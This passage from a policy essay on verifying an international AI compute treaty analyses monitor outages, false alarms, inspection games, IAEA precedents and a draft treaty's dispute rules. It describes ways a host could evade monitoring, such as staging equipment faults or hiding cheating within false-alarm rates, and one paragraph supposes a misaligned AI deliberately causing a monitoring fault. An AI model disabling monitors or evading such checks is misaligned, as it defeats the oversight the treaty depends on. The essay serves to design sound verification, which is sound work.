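A country can use the same numbers to work out how sure it must be of a finding before it restarts. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6. Restarting therefore gets the country 1.0, while waiting gets it 2.5 if the finding is false and 0.6 if it is true. Restarting is better only if the finding is more than 79 percent likely to be true. In the invented regime with 50,000 monitors, only about one in 14 of the alerts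 that reached inspectors, or 7 percent, was real.

Gan chose these values for illustration, and no evidence supports them. Still, a single unexplained fault will usually be too weak a reason to end a treaty, so a cheater can expect a milder response.

### Can a cheater hide among the false alarms?

Some readers of Cankaya's draft thought that a cheater might not need to avoid detection. In a comment on Cankaya's post, Fowler doubted the plan to use inspector agents, AI programs that would judge whether the work on the chips broke the rules. Fowler expected the agents to flag so much honest work that a cheater could persuade the verifier to ignore them.

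A second commenter added that a cheater could keep its violations within the normal rate of false alarms, while the verifier learned from those alarms to ignore anomalies. The false-alarm rate comes from the detector, so it limits what any investigator can establish.

Suppose the verifier replays 3,200 samples a day and 1 percent of honest samples fail. About 32 fail on an average day, give or take six. A host that falsified 0.1 percent of its records would add only about three failures a day, so the verifier would need about a month of samples to detect the excess clearly.

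Even that assumes the verifier knows the honest failure rate exactly. If it knows only that the rate is between 0.9 and 1.1 percent, more samples won't help. A host that planned to cheat would therefore want its equipment to look unreliable while the two sides measured the normal rate. The verifier could protect itself by measuring the rate on identical equipment of its own and comparing rates across many hosts.

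In reply to the second commenter's doubts about replay, Cankaya argues that inference already normally gives repeatable results under fixed conditions. He names common software such as vLLM and TensorRT-LLM, and says that DeepSeek V4's inference code gives the same result whatever the batch size. This also benefits developers by making training more stable.

If exact replay works as well in practice as it did in Cankaya's demonstration for inference, the honest failure rate would fall almost to zero, and the verifier would have a 96 percent chance of finding a falsified record on the first day. The commenter conceded the point for inference.

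The rest of the objection stands. Training is harder to replay than inference, so Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready. The commenter thinks the evidence from such audits is the most ambiguous of all. Inspector agents would also have to judge what a model was used for, a question that often has no exact answer. The draft lists the agents' false-positive rate among its open questions.

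Cankaya mentions a useful precedent in Clio, Anthropic's tool for analyzing how customers use its models. Anthropic keeps Clio's results separate from automatic enforcement. A treaty could do the same with the findings of inspector agents.

Exact replay doesn't help with outages either, because a failed monitor leaves no trustworthy record to replay. If better replay makes it harder to disguise violations as innocent mismatches, cheaters will have more reason to fake equipment failures.

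Another reader noted that the draft considers only human cheaters. A misaligned AI model running on the monitored chips might act regardless of whether it would be caught, so penalties might not deter it. It could also deliberately cause a fault without the host's knowledge. Rules that respond to the gap in monitoring would still work in that case, but rules that depend on finding a guilty government would not.

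### What inspection games can and can't settle

Game theorists have studied how an inspector should act when an operator may cheat. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) models an inspector who has one inspection a year, followed by a perfect check at year's end. The operator wants a violation to go undetected for as long as possible.

If inspections always took place on June 1, the operator would begin its violation on June 2, and if the operator always began on a known date, the inspector would arrive just afterward. Both therefore choose their dates at random. If inspections are error-free, the inspector should come at a random time in the first 63 percent of the year, with later dates in that period more likely. The violation then lasts 4.4 months on average.

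False alarms make this slightly worse. If an honest operator has a 20 percent chance of a false alarm at the inspection, the average rises to 4.6 months. An operator who has been waiting to cheat learns from the alarm that the year's only inspection is over and can start at once. A treaty with a fixed yearly quota of inspections would have the same weakness if the verifier used its last one in September. Renewing part of the quota each month would shorten the period in which the host knew it was safe from inspection.

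This game assumes that the operator will cheat and can choose only when. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2011) also gives the operator the option to comply. In its model, an inspector makes two unannounced visits a year, and the operator gains more the longer a violation goes undetected. If the visits never miss a violation and never cause false alarms, the operator does best to comply as long as the sanction outweighs the gain from four months of cheating.

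False alarms raise that threshold because they harm honest operators, which makes honesty less attractive. The threshold rises by about a day and a half if each visit has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm whose harm to the operator equals the gain from one month of cheating. If the chance is 20 percent and the harm equals six months' gain, the threshold rises from 4 months to 5.2.

Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that planners can ignore false alarms, which is reasonable for two visits a year to a nuclear plant. Ignoring them is much less safe with thousands of monitors if their alarms can shut down a data center, because false alarms would be more frequent and more expensive.

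The inspector in the model can also use fixed dates, as long as the operator doesn't know them in advance. But this works because, in the model, the operator can begin cheating only at the start of the year or right after an inspection. A data center operator can start prohibited work at any hour, so random dates are safer.

An earlier version, in *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005), let the inspector choose each date after the previous visit. Avenhaus and Krieger found that this made no difference to either side's result. It should have helped the inspector a little, since an inspector who has cleared a false alarm knows that the operator was honest until then, but they suggest that the operator adjusts its own plans to cancel the advantage.

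The treaty should keep the dates secret but make the rules public. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) study an inspector who announces the procedures in advance. They find that, under reasonable assumptions, the other side's best response is to comply, even though false alarms are possible.

The games of Rothenstein and Zamir and of Avenhaus and Krieger both assume that an investigation always reveals whether an alarm was false, and that a perfect check ends the year. Nuclear inspectors can come fairly close to this, but verifiers of past computing can't. The games are a good guide to when to inspect, but they assume the attribution problem is already solved.

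### Examining failed units together

The two sides could jointly examine a failed monitor in a laboratory. Cankaya proposes something similar for the optical parts that split light or let it pass in only one direction. These are simple enough for both sides to check under a microscope. If a full check would destroy a part, technicians should be able to swap it immediately and send it to a lab.

Electronics are harder to examine. Under Cankaya's scheme, no party trusts a chip that a rival made, even after inspection, because researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide changes in a chip that inspectors would probably miss even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

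A lab can probably identify a burned-out power supply or a cut fiber, but it may not find out why a program stopped. Even when it finds the cause, it can't determine the motive. A careful cheater would also choose a failure that looks ordinary, so a lab report with no sign of tampering reduces suspicion only slightly.

Suppose the lab examines the 1,000 outages imagined earlier, ten of which hosts staged. It finds an innocent cause for 90 percent of the real accidents and, by mistake, for 20 percent of the staged ones. That leaves 107 unexplained failures, eight of them staged. Staged failures make up 7.5 percent of the unexplained cases, compared with 1 percent of all the outages. That share justifies an audit but is far below the 79 percent in Gan's example.

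The evidence also has to reach the lab intact. An examination means little if the host has kept the unit for weeks, as Iran did with the cameras from Karaj. A treaty could require both sides to seal a failed unit on camera the same day and store it for years. A cheater would then have to worry about every test that someone may invent later, which is an argument Cankaya makes for stored records.

Examining a failed monitor takes time, and delays matter more as chips improve. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a secret program needs less and less time to catch up. The example agreement holds for 18.9 months if countries can respond to a finding immediately, 14.8 months if the response takes a month, and 10.9 months if it takes two. Waiting for a lab report would cause a similar delay. The verifier should therefore be able to demand a working monitor, or a halt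 to the chips, before anyone knows why the old one failed.

### Who carries out the repairs?

A host whose own technicians repair the monitors can prolong an outage and tamper with the evidence. If the verifier takes charge of repairs, the host can delay them only by refusing access, which inspectors can document.

Verifier custody brings in foreign technicians and also lets the verifier delay a repair. If the chips have to stay off until the repair is done, a delay harms the rival without harming the verifier.

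A shared procedure would avoid most of this. The host's staff could install a sealed spare while the verifier watched by camera, then put the failed unit in a box that neither side could open alone. The host might have two hours to provide access, and the verifier 12 hours to approve the replacement. A verifier that missed its deadline would pay for the idle chips, although the host could still lose valuable time.

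### Audits after an outage

An audit after an outage raises the chance of exposing a staged one. Auditors could replay work from just before and after the outage, check seals and question staff. Suppose the verifier exposes 10 percent of staged outages without an audit and 60 percent with one, and the penalty is five times the gain from cheating. Without audits, the expected penalty is only half the gain. If the verifier audits a random third of all outages, the expected penalty rises to about 1.3 times the gain, so a cheater should expect to lose more than it gains.

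Auditing enough outages is difficult because there are so many. A country with 100 sites and four outages a year at each has 400 outages a year, so auditing a third of them takes about 133 visits. The quota of 20 inspections used earlier would cover only one outage in 20. The expected penalty would then be about 0.6 times the gain, so a country would again benefit from cheating.

Backup monitors make the plan practical by reducing the number of outages that need an audit. If every site has two monitors and 5 percent of failures disable both, only about 20 of the 400 outages leave a site unmonitored. The verifier could audit all of them, which would raise the expected penalty to three times the gain. The cheater couldn't hide among the other 380 outages, because a second monitor was working during those.

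The quota is just large enough for this and leaves nothing for unexplained alerts. A real treaty would need a separate allowance for audits after gaps, and those audits should still be partly random. The host would know that auditors were coming, but not which records they would choose or whether they would return a month later. To prevent either side from controlling which records are chosen, each could commit to a secret number in advance, and the two numbers together would determine the sample.

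### Ten outages where four were expected

A verifier can also check whether a site has more failures than chance would explain. Suppose a site should have four outages a year, based on the equipment's record elsewhere, but has ten. If outages happen independently and at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of ten or more is about 0.8 percent.

For a single site chosen in advance, that is fairly strong evidence that something is wrong. It is much weaker when the verifier watches 100 sites and notices the worst one. The chance that at least one of 100 honest sites has ten or more outages is

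1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 56%

In most years, then, at least one honest host would be flagged. To keep the chance of flagging any honest site below 1 percent a year, the verifier would have to raise the threshold from ten outages to 14. But it would then miss most cheaters. A host that staged six outages on top of its real ones would reach ten outages in 57 percent of years and 14 in only 5 percent.

The 0.8 percent figure also depends on the expected number of outages being correct. If the site actually averages six outages a year because of poor maintenance, the chance of ten or more is about 8 percent. And if one power cut disables five monitors, the verifier should count one event, because five outages from one cause are weak evidence about the host's honesty.

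An unusual number of failures is a good reason to review a site's maintenance, but a poor basis for accusing the host of faking them. Counting failures also won't catch a host that stages one outage at the right moment.

The timing of failures could reveal more if the verifier controls part of it. In the disputed nuclear cases, the event that made a gap in monitoring useful could also have broken the equipment. The verifier could avoid this problem by choosing at random when each site's backup monitor is out of service for maintenance, and telling the host. Accidental failures of the main monitor shouldn't follow that schedule, but a host that wanted a real gap would need the main monitor to fail while the backup was out.

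Suppose that the backup is out of service on a random 10 percent of days, and that four of the main monitor's five failures happen on those days. At an honest site, the chance of this is about one in 2,200. Across 100 honest sites, the chance that at least one shows this pattern is under 5 percent. The maintenance crew would have to stay away from the main monitor, since a technician who accidentally knocked out a cable would create the same pattern.

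A host that knew about the test would probably avoid those days. It would then have to stage its failures while the backup was working, which would gain it nothing.

### Making downtime costly whatever its cause

A treaty could attach the same consequence to every monitoring gap, regardless of fault, so that no one would have to establish what caused it. No arms control agreement seems to have such a rule, so the case for it rests on reasoning about incentives rather than on experience.

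The simplest approach is to charge a fee for each monitoring gap, but it is hard to set the fee at a useful level. Suppose a staged gap is worth $1 billion to a cheater, and an honest host has one accidental gap every five years. A $1 billion fee would deter staging but cost the honest host an average of $200 million a year. Honest hosts would accept a lower fee more easily, but a cheater might just pay it.

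The power-off rule works better because the chips stop when the last monitor fails, so a staged failure gives the host no computing time. This denies a cheater whatever the prohibited model would have been worth, while an honest host loses only the idle hours.

Exceptions would bring back the attribution problem. If the host could keep its chips running after a storm, a cyberattack or a supplier's mistake, it would have a reason to claim that one of these had caused the outage. It would be better to stop the chips whatever the cause and have the two sides decide later who pays for the lost time. An investigation could then take months without leaving unmonitored chips running, and if it reached the wrong conclusion, one side would lose money but the treaty would survive.

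### When the verifier causes the fault

If a treaty requires the host's chips to stop whenever monitoring fails, the verifier can stop them by faking a failure. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, one 12-hour shutdown a month would waste about $13 million of hardware time a year. That is small compared with the cost of the site, but a single shutdown during a military crisis could do far more harm.

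A verifier could also use faults to extract secrets. Its cluster in the isolated computing room has access to the host's data, and the verifier could make that cluster disagree with the others to block a result. Cankaya counts each such fault as one leaked bit and warns that even a few bits from that room could matter.

The leak could be larger if the verifier also learns which check failed. The position of one fault among 3,200 daily checks could convey almost 12 bits. Four such faults in a year could convey up to 76 bits, more than half of a typical 128-bit encryption key but far less than a trained model. If the room released only one combined result a day, the same four faults could convey about 29 bits.

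The agreed fault rate that Cankaya proposes has to be well above the average, or honest equipment will often exceed it. If a device has two accidental faults a year on average, a limit of two would trigger an investigation in about a third of years. A limit of six would do so in fewer than one year in 200. But a dishonest verifier could then add four deliberate faults in a typical year and stay within the limit, just as a host could hide cheating among false alarms.

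The agreed rate therefore caps the damage but does not prevent it. One commenter suspected that the host could also exploit the fault budget, for example by damaging the verifier's device until its faults exceeded the limit. Joint custody of failed units would make that riskier for the host.

Wrong results from a tap are easier to trace than an outage, which either side could have caused. The host can recalculate every hash to show that a tap made a mistake, and the treaty could count such mistakes against whoever built the device.

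Investigations can leak information too. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who study why arms control is rare, argue that access that reassures one state about another's compliance can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, applies their argument to AI. For example, a detailed report on why a data center lost power helps the verifier judge an excuse, but it also shows how to cut the power again. The joint lab should therefore report only whether it found an innocent cause, and keep the details of the site under joint seal.

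Reciprocity offers some further protection. In a treaty between the United States and China, each would monitor the other's sites and have its own sites monitored, so a government that caused faults at its rival's sites could expect the same at its own. This protects the side with more computing power less well, because it would lose more if each side caused shutdowns at the other's sites.

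## When should a gap count as noncompliance, and who decides?

Nuclear law suggests that a monitoring gap should seldom count as noncompliance in itself, but that hiding the gap or preventing inspectors from investigating it should count. It is harder to say who should decide. Under the most detailed draft of an AI treaty, the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own data centers and findings against themselves.

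### What nuclear law distinguishes

*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) is the template for safeguards agreements with states that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Under the template and the IAEA's working rules, a problem can fall into one of four categories.

| Category | Meaning | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed inspection goal | Inspectors didn't complete the checks that a site required | IAEA staff | Staff look for the reason and ask the state to correct it |
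| Anomaly | Something could indicate diversion, or could prevent the IAEA from reaching a conclusion | IAEA staff | Staff investigate, and may tell the Board of Governors if they can't resolve it |
| Inability to verify | The IAEA can't confirm that no material went into weapons | The Board | The Board may report the state to the UN Security Council |
| Noncompliance | The state has seriously broken its agreement | The Board, after a report from inspectors | The Board must tell the state to remedy the problem, and must report it to the Security Council and the General Assembly |

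The Board consists of 35 member states and decides most questions by majority vote, so an accused state can't block a finding.

Inspectors used to miss their goals fairly often. According to FDD's *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), 276 facilities in 2000 held material that a state could use in a bomb without enriching or irradiating it further. Inspectors fully met their timeliness goals at 85 percent of these facilities and partly met them at 7 percent, which leaves about 22 facilities where they missed them. The IAEA Board found no state noncompliant that year. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, counts only six findings of noncompliance up to 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

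A failed camera will usually lead to a missed goal at worst. Inspectors lose some evidence that the material stayed in place, but they can normally fall back on the material accounts, and the failure itself doesn't show that anyone moved the material. Tampering is more serious because the IAEA lists it among the methods a state might use to conceal a diversion, but someone has to show that tampering caused the failure.

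An inability to verify is more serious, and the Board can act on it without proof of wrongdoing. The diplomats who negotiated the template expected that the IAEA would rarely be able to prove diversion, since inspectors are unlikely to find a finished weapon, so they let the Board report a state if the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Carlson doesn't think this allows the Board to treat everything unknown as diversion. The usual standard in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities, which means diversion must be more likely than not. The Board must also consider how much assurance the working safeguards provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to explain itself.

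IAEA staff can also say they don't know enough to vouch for a state, without accusing it of anything. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) mentions one state for which the agency could not conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 2019, though it had drawn that conclusion before. A compute treaty would need a similar category for a site where a monitor failed and nobody can reconstruct what the chips were doing.

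Lawyers disagree about how serious a violation has to be before it counts as noncompliance. The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines noncompliance as a state's violation of its obligations under its safeguards agreement. Carlson argues that it should mean violating a provision essential to the agreement's purpose, because the IAEA's Board has to report noncompliance to the Security Council. The Board's practice fits this narrower meaning better. South Korea in 2004 and Egypt in 2005 had failed to declare nuclear material or activities, and the Board considered both cases very serious but made no finding of noncompliance. Carlson blames the failures on problems such as poor training and regulators who lacked independence.

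Drafters of a compute treaty should define noncompliance before anyone signs. Under a broad definition, a maintenance report that arrived a day late would count as noncompliance.

### When obstruction is enough

A state can break its safeguards agreement without diverting anything. Carlson argues that if a state refuses to cooperate and the IAEA can't do its job as a result, the refusal alone is enough for a finding of noncompliance. The Board doesn't need to decide whether the state was hiding a diversion, which it probably couldn't find out anyway. Carlson's examples are a state that doesn't facilitate a special inspection and one that ignores the Board's demand for urgent action.

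The template shows how an accident can turn into obstruction. Suppose a wall collapses at a fuel store and someone could carry material out. The state must send the IAEA a special report "without delay". After consulting the state, the IAEA may make a special inspection to check the report. If they disagree about access, the state can take the question to the Board, and either side can take it to a tribunal of three arbitrators. But if the matter is urgent, the Board can demand action immediately, even during a dispute. If the Board finds that the IAEA is unable to carry out its verification, the arbitrators can't review that finding.

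The state would break its agreement by concealing the collapse or shutting inspectors out, but the weak wall itself isn't a violation. The same reasoning applies well to data centers. A treaty could require the host to report a dead network tap without delay, and could treat failure to report it as a violation even if the tap had failed by accident.

Hosts sometimes have good reasons to keep inspectors out. The template allows for unusual circumstances, but requires the state and the IAEA to promptly arrange another way for inspectors to do their work. As of 2022, no state had used this provision. Carlson distinguishes a legitimate delay from a refusal by whether the state makes a good-faith effort to find an alternative. After a fire, for example, a host could reasonably keep inspectors out of a data hall for a day, but it couldn't reasonably refuse to hand over the stored hashes from before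 the fire or to let inspectors confirm from outside that the building had no power.

### How the MIRI draft would handle a dispute

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives an Executive Council the final say. The Council would at first have two members, the United States and China, and could add others later. A dispute would go through these steps:

1. A party that is worried about another's compliance notifies that party, the Council and the head of the treaty's technical body. It can raise an "ambiguous situation" without alleging a violation.
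2. The other party acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and provides clarification within five days.
3. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the worried party can ask the Council for help and request a challenge inspection. The technical body can gather documents and hold closed sessions.
4. The Council approves the inspection by consensus. The host then has 24 hours to let inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it.
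5. A team that both the inspected party and the requesting party have approved carries out the inspection. Each party has to accept at most 20 such inspections a year in its territory, unless the Council agrees on another number.
6. The Council decides whether there was a violation. If so, it can require more monitoring, make the party give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyberattacks to military strikes.

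The deadlines are short by diplomatic standards. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modeled this procedure, allows ten days for clarification. They halved that because AI advances quickly, and they say even five days may need to be shortened. A large site would surely need a shorter deadline. Even if the Council approved an inspection instantly, a host that took the full five days to clarify and another 24 hours to admit inspectors would have time to perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations on 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is 20 times the draft's limit for a training run.

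The Council might not approve an inspection, because it decides by consensus and either power could block an inspection on its own soil. The same rule seems to apply to a finding of violation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of its council vote to stop it.

The draft partly makes up for this by letting the two powers check each other independently. The technical body must share everything it learns with both, and each runs its own intelligence effort. A party with credible evidence of prohibited development can also take Protective Actions without the Council's approval, although it should normally try sanctions and similar measures first. The Council reviews the action afterward, but if a Council member took the action, it could presumably veto any criticism of itself.

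So an accused power could block the mild responses but not the drastic ones. This is a bad way to handle monitor outages, because most will be accidents. A government that couldn't get an inspection would have to either accept the uncertainty or act on its own. The draft also doesn't say whether an unexplained outage counts as credible evidence.

The problem is less serious at declared data centers. The draft's challenge inspections are meant for suspected sites, while declared sites would have continuous monitoring and possibly on-site inspectors, who could examine a failed tap without a vote. But the draft allows less physical access at sites sensitive for national security, so an outage at a military data center would be both the most worrying and the hardest to clear up.

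### A rule for broken chips but not for broken monitors

The draft counts broken chips as working until the technical body has certified their destruction. The host may not destroy them without oversight or sell their parts without permission.

This rule doesn't require anyone to judge the host's honesty. A verifier can't easily tell a dead chip from one that the host has set aside for later, so the draft treats the chip as set aside until the host shows that it is dead. The host is in the best position to show this because it has the chip. It also has a reason to do so quickly, since every chip on the register counts toward the verifier's estimate of the site's capacity.

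The draft has no comparable rule for monitors. It sets no deadline for reporting a failure or completing a repair, and it doesn't specify who makes the repair or whether the lost hours count against anyone. It bans interference with satellites and other remote sensing, but doesn't expressly extend the ban to a tap or a camera inside a data center. Tampering with one would presumably violate the host's duty to accept continuous verification. The power-off rule would cover an outage that left the verifier without sufficient assurance, unless either power vetoed its use.

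Scher and colleagues leave many details to annexes, and a drafter could use one to extend the broken-chip rule to monitors. Chips behind a failed monitor would count as running at full speed until the host showed otherwise. As with broken chips, this would affect the accounts without implying guilt.

Elsewhere, the draft does make a presumption against a party that develops AI above the limits without authorization. It assumes that the party is aiming for superintelligence, so nobody has to prove the motive. But someone still has to show that the development took place, and an outage makes that difficult.

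### Four rules a treaty could adopt

The strictest rule would treat any unexplained gap as a breach. Its main advantage is that a cheater gains nothing from a good excuse, and the verifier never has to work out what the host intended. It also puts the burden on the host, which controls the building, power supply and repair crew and so has the most influence over how often monitors fail.

The word "unexplained" is ambiguous, though. A burned-out power supply explains why a monitor stopped, but not what the chips did while it was off. If the treaty accepts the cause of the outage as an explanation, cheaters will use burned-out power supplies as an excuse. If it demands an account of what the chips did, nearly every gap at a running site is a breach. In the earlier example of a country with 100 sites, about 20 outages a year left a site with no working monitor. If a treaty declared 20 breaches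 a year in an honest country, its members would soon leave or stop taking it seriously. Under this rule, a rival could also cause a breach through sabotage.

A treaty could instead require proof that the host intended to cheat. The best argument for this is that a finding under the MIRI draft can lead to sanctions or even an attack, and no government wants to risk those because a technician unplugged the wrong cable. Hosts would be much more willing to sign such a treaty. But verifiers could almost never meet the standard, because laboratory examinations and statistics rarely reveal a motive, so the rule would benefit a covert adversary. The diplomats who wrote the nuclear template faced the same problem and deliberately avoided such a high standard.

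Numerical limits make it unnecessary to judge a host's motive. The treaty would set a maximum number of unmonitored chip-hours, and a host that exceeded it would be in breach whatever the cause. Hosts would know the limit in advance and could buy backup monitors to stay within it. In Daley's hypothetical US–Chinese agreement on declaring large training runs, the parties would similarly agree beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences are.

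The IAEA has used numbers this way to grade its own inspections, not to judge states. According to FDD, inspectors partly attained a timeliness goal if they completed the required checks in more than 70 percent of the intervals and no deadline slipped by more than 30 percent. They failed to attain it if they missed either threshold.

A closer precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues cite it as an example of how a numerical limit can prevent arguments about vague wording. Weapons designers couldn't predict the size of an explosion exactly, so the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations about them. A compute treaty needs a very similar rule for outages. The 1974 treaty didn't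 prevent all disputes, however. In the 1980s the United States said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, based on uncertain seismic estimates.

Unmonitored chip-hours should be easier to measure than explosions, as long as the monitors regularly report that they are working. The main weakness of a limit is that a cheater can use everything below it. For example, a host that knows it is allowed seven unmonitored hours a year can plan to use all seven.

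The remaining option is to let the parties judge each case. A 30-hour outage during a hurricane deserves different treatment from one in the week after a defector reports a secret training run, and no formula can anticipate every circumstance. Discretion was useful in the cases of South Korea and Egypt, because the Board could call their failures very serious without triggering a referral to the Security Council.

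Discretion without a procedure is much riskier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a US–Chinese deal in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. The deal would make compute use visible to both governments and let each destroy the other's compute if it accepted losing its own. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan includes almost nothing on how the governments would settle disagreements without destroying compute. In one episode set in 2031, American regulators want to ban a Chinese technique that Chinese regulators consider safe. The US president phones Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

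The critic argues that governments sign agreements to narrow what they have to bargain over, and would hesitate to sign one that leaves everything to bargaining. The plan may lack a procedure because any procedure acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing. In a follow-up comment, the critic compares the plan with nuclear deterrence. Radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air, but no instrument gives such a clear signal that someone is building a dangerous AI. A monitor outage is even less clear, since it shows only that information is missing.

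One of the plan's authors replied to the essay that they had debated how much structure to impose and still thought they had chosen well. The author added that research transparency and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present even if countries had to settle disputes case by case, and that the authors would welcome a better procedure. This is a fair defense for disputes about research, since a treaty can't settle all of them in advance, but a weak one for outages. Outages will happen every year, they are much alike, and the parties can measure them, so there is little excuse for leaving them to a phone call between presidents.

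### A 30-hour outage under each rule

Suppose an electrical fault disables both network taps and the power meter at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The chips have a separate power supply and keep running. Technicians restore the monitors after 30 hours. A laboratory finds a burned-out component but can't tell whether anyone overloaded it on purpose.

The site has now run for 3 million unmonitored chip-hours. At 40 percent utilization, that is enough for about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations. For the numerical rule, I assume a site's yearly allowance is a tenth of the largest permitted training run.

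| Rule | Verdict | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Any unexplained gap is a breach | Breach, unless the burned-out component counts as an explanation | How the treaty defines "unexplained" |
| Only proven intent is a breach | No breach | Whether the laboratory can establish a motive |
| Exceeding a numerical limit is a breach | Breach if the treaty limits training to 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ operations, but not if the limit is 10²⁶ | The length of the outage and the number of chips |
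| The parties judge case by case | Either | Relations between the two governments that week |

Under the proven-intent rule, the host would face no consequences even though it could have trained a model with four times the compute that the MIRI draft allows. The unexplained-gap rule could put an honest host in breach because of a component that costs a few dollars.

The numerical rule is the most predictable, but whether the outage counts as a breach depends on the training limit. The outage would use 43 times the yearly allowance if the limit were 10²⁴, about four times at 10²⁵, and less than half at 10²⁶. This is reasonable, because the same 30 hours would get a cheater much closer to a strict limit than to a loose one. But the rule only establishes a breach afterward, and the verifier would have preferred the chips to stop during the outage.

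Judging the case individually would take the longest. Under the MIRI procedure, the host would have 36 hours just to acknowledge the other side's concern. By that deadline, the monitors would have been working again for six hours.

### Inspections that nobody has to request

To get around the veto, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, researchers connected with Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, want anomalies in computing to trigger inspections automatically, so that verification doesn't depend on one state's willingness to accuse another. Their reason is that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* bases this conclusion on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015.

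The case for automatic triggers is even stronger in a treaty between the United States and China, because the accused would itself be a great power. Each side would agree to the inspection when it signed the treaty, before it knew whose monitor would fail.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibrating the triggers for later work, and this would be difficult for anomalies. Honest sites will often do something unusual, and the hypothetical regime with 50,000 monitors produced 5,000 spurious alerts a year. If each one triggered an inspection, inspectors would have to carry out about 14 a day. Outages are a much better trigger because the technical body only has to multiply hours by chips, and backup monitors keep the number of real gaps small.

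A rival could still set off an inspection by cutting a cable. The inspection would be a nuisance, and the inspectors might learn something about the site, but the host would not be in breach. In the Uppsala database, bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. The researchers favor a permanent international inspectorate for a treaty with many members, partly because states find it harder to dismiss its findings as political. Even in a two-party treaty, a neutral team would be better for inspections that start automatically, because a rival could not use sabotage to get its own people into the site.

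### The same outage on a graduated ladder

A treaty can use numerical limits, automatic inspections and political judgment at different stages. Suppose a treaty limits training to 10²⁵ operations, which would give this site a grace period of seven hours. The response to the 30-hour outage might then go as follows, though the other deadlines are illustrative.

1. **Notice.** The monitors stop sending their regular signals, so both sides know within minutes. The host has an hour to report how many chips are affected and what it thinks went wrong.
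2. **Repair.** The host's staff try sealed spares while the verifier watches. The spares don't work either, because the fault is in the power supply.
3. **Restriction.** After seven hours the host has to switch the chips off, whatever the cause of the outage. An inspector stationed at the site confirms that the halls are dark.
4. **Inspection.** The same deadline triggers an inspection without a vote, and the host has 24 hours to admit the team. The inspectors check the seals and the chip register, and replay work from before and after the gap.
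5. **Finding.** The technical body reports how many chip-hours nobody can account for, the probable cause, and whether the host met each deadline. The Council considers a breach only if the host missed a deadline or obstructed the inspectors.

The host has 700,000 unmonitored chip-hours instead of 3 million, enough for a tenth of a prohibited run. It loses 23 hours of computing, which costs about $2 million in idle hardware, but nobody accuses it of noncompliance. It has used up its allowance for the year, so in the next outage it would have to switch the chips off immediately.

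Because an inspector is at the site, the verifier can confirm the shutdown at hour seven. If the nearest inspector were 12 hours away, the verifier would have to count another five hours, or 500,000 chip-hours.

The report in the last step resembles the technical conclusion that inspectors write under the IAEA's template. They report how much material is unaccounted for, with the margin of error, but don't judge whether the state is guilty. Engineers from both countries could probably agree on how many chip-hours were unaccounted for even when their governments disagreed about what that meant.

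Suppose another host has the same electrical fault but keeps its chips running after seven hours and turns the inspectors away. The verifier still can't tell whether anyone staged the fault, but this host chose to break two clear rules, and the verifier can document both violations without a laboratory. This reasoning adds deadlines to Carlson's argument about refusal.

One weakness of the ladder is that a host in the middle of a prohibited training run might prefer to refuse an inspection and accept the penalty for refusing. Many countries deal with the same problem among drunk drivers by punishing a driver who refuses a breath test about as severely as one who fails it. A compute treaty would likewise need to punish keeping the chips running or locking out inspectors as severely as an illegal training run.

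### Who makes the finding?

Only the last step of the ladder, declaring a breach, requires a vote. If a council of two countries decides by consensus, the accused can block the declaration, but if the accused loses its vote, the accuser decides alone. Other countries could break the tie, but the critic of Plan A doubts that either the United States or China would give them that power.

The nuclear template suggests arbitration for ordinary disputes. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If a side fails to name its arbitrator within 30 days, or the two can't agree on a third, the president of the International Court of Justice can make the appointment. A compute treaty could use such a panel to decide who pays for idle chips, where a delay of months does little harm, but the panel would be far too slow to decide whether the chips may run.

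Another option is to reverse the consensus rule, so that the technical body's report stands unless both powers reject it. The World Trade Organization, which the critic holds up as a model of dispute settlement, adopts its panels' rulings this way. But the United States has blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A country that loses a dispute can now leave it unresolved by filing an appeal.

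No voting rule can force a great power to accept a verdict. The earlier steps matter more, because they limit unmonitored computing and create a record before anyone votes. If the accused vetoed a finding, its rival would have to decide on its own how to respond, and under the MIRI draft its options would include sabotage and military strikes. A documented refusal to stop the chips would be a much better basis for that decision than an unexplained outage, though it wouldn't prove that the host had trained anything.
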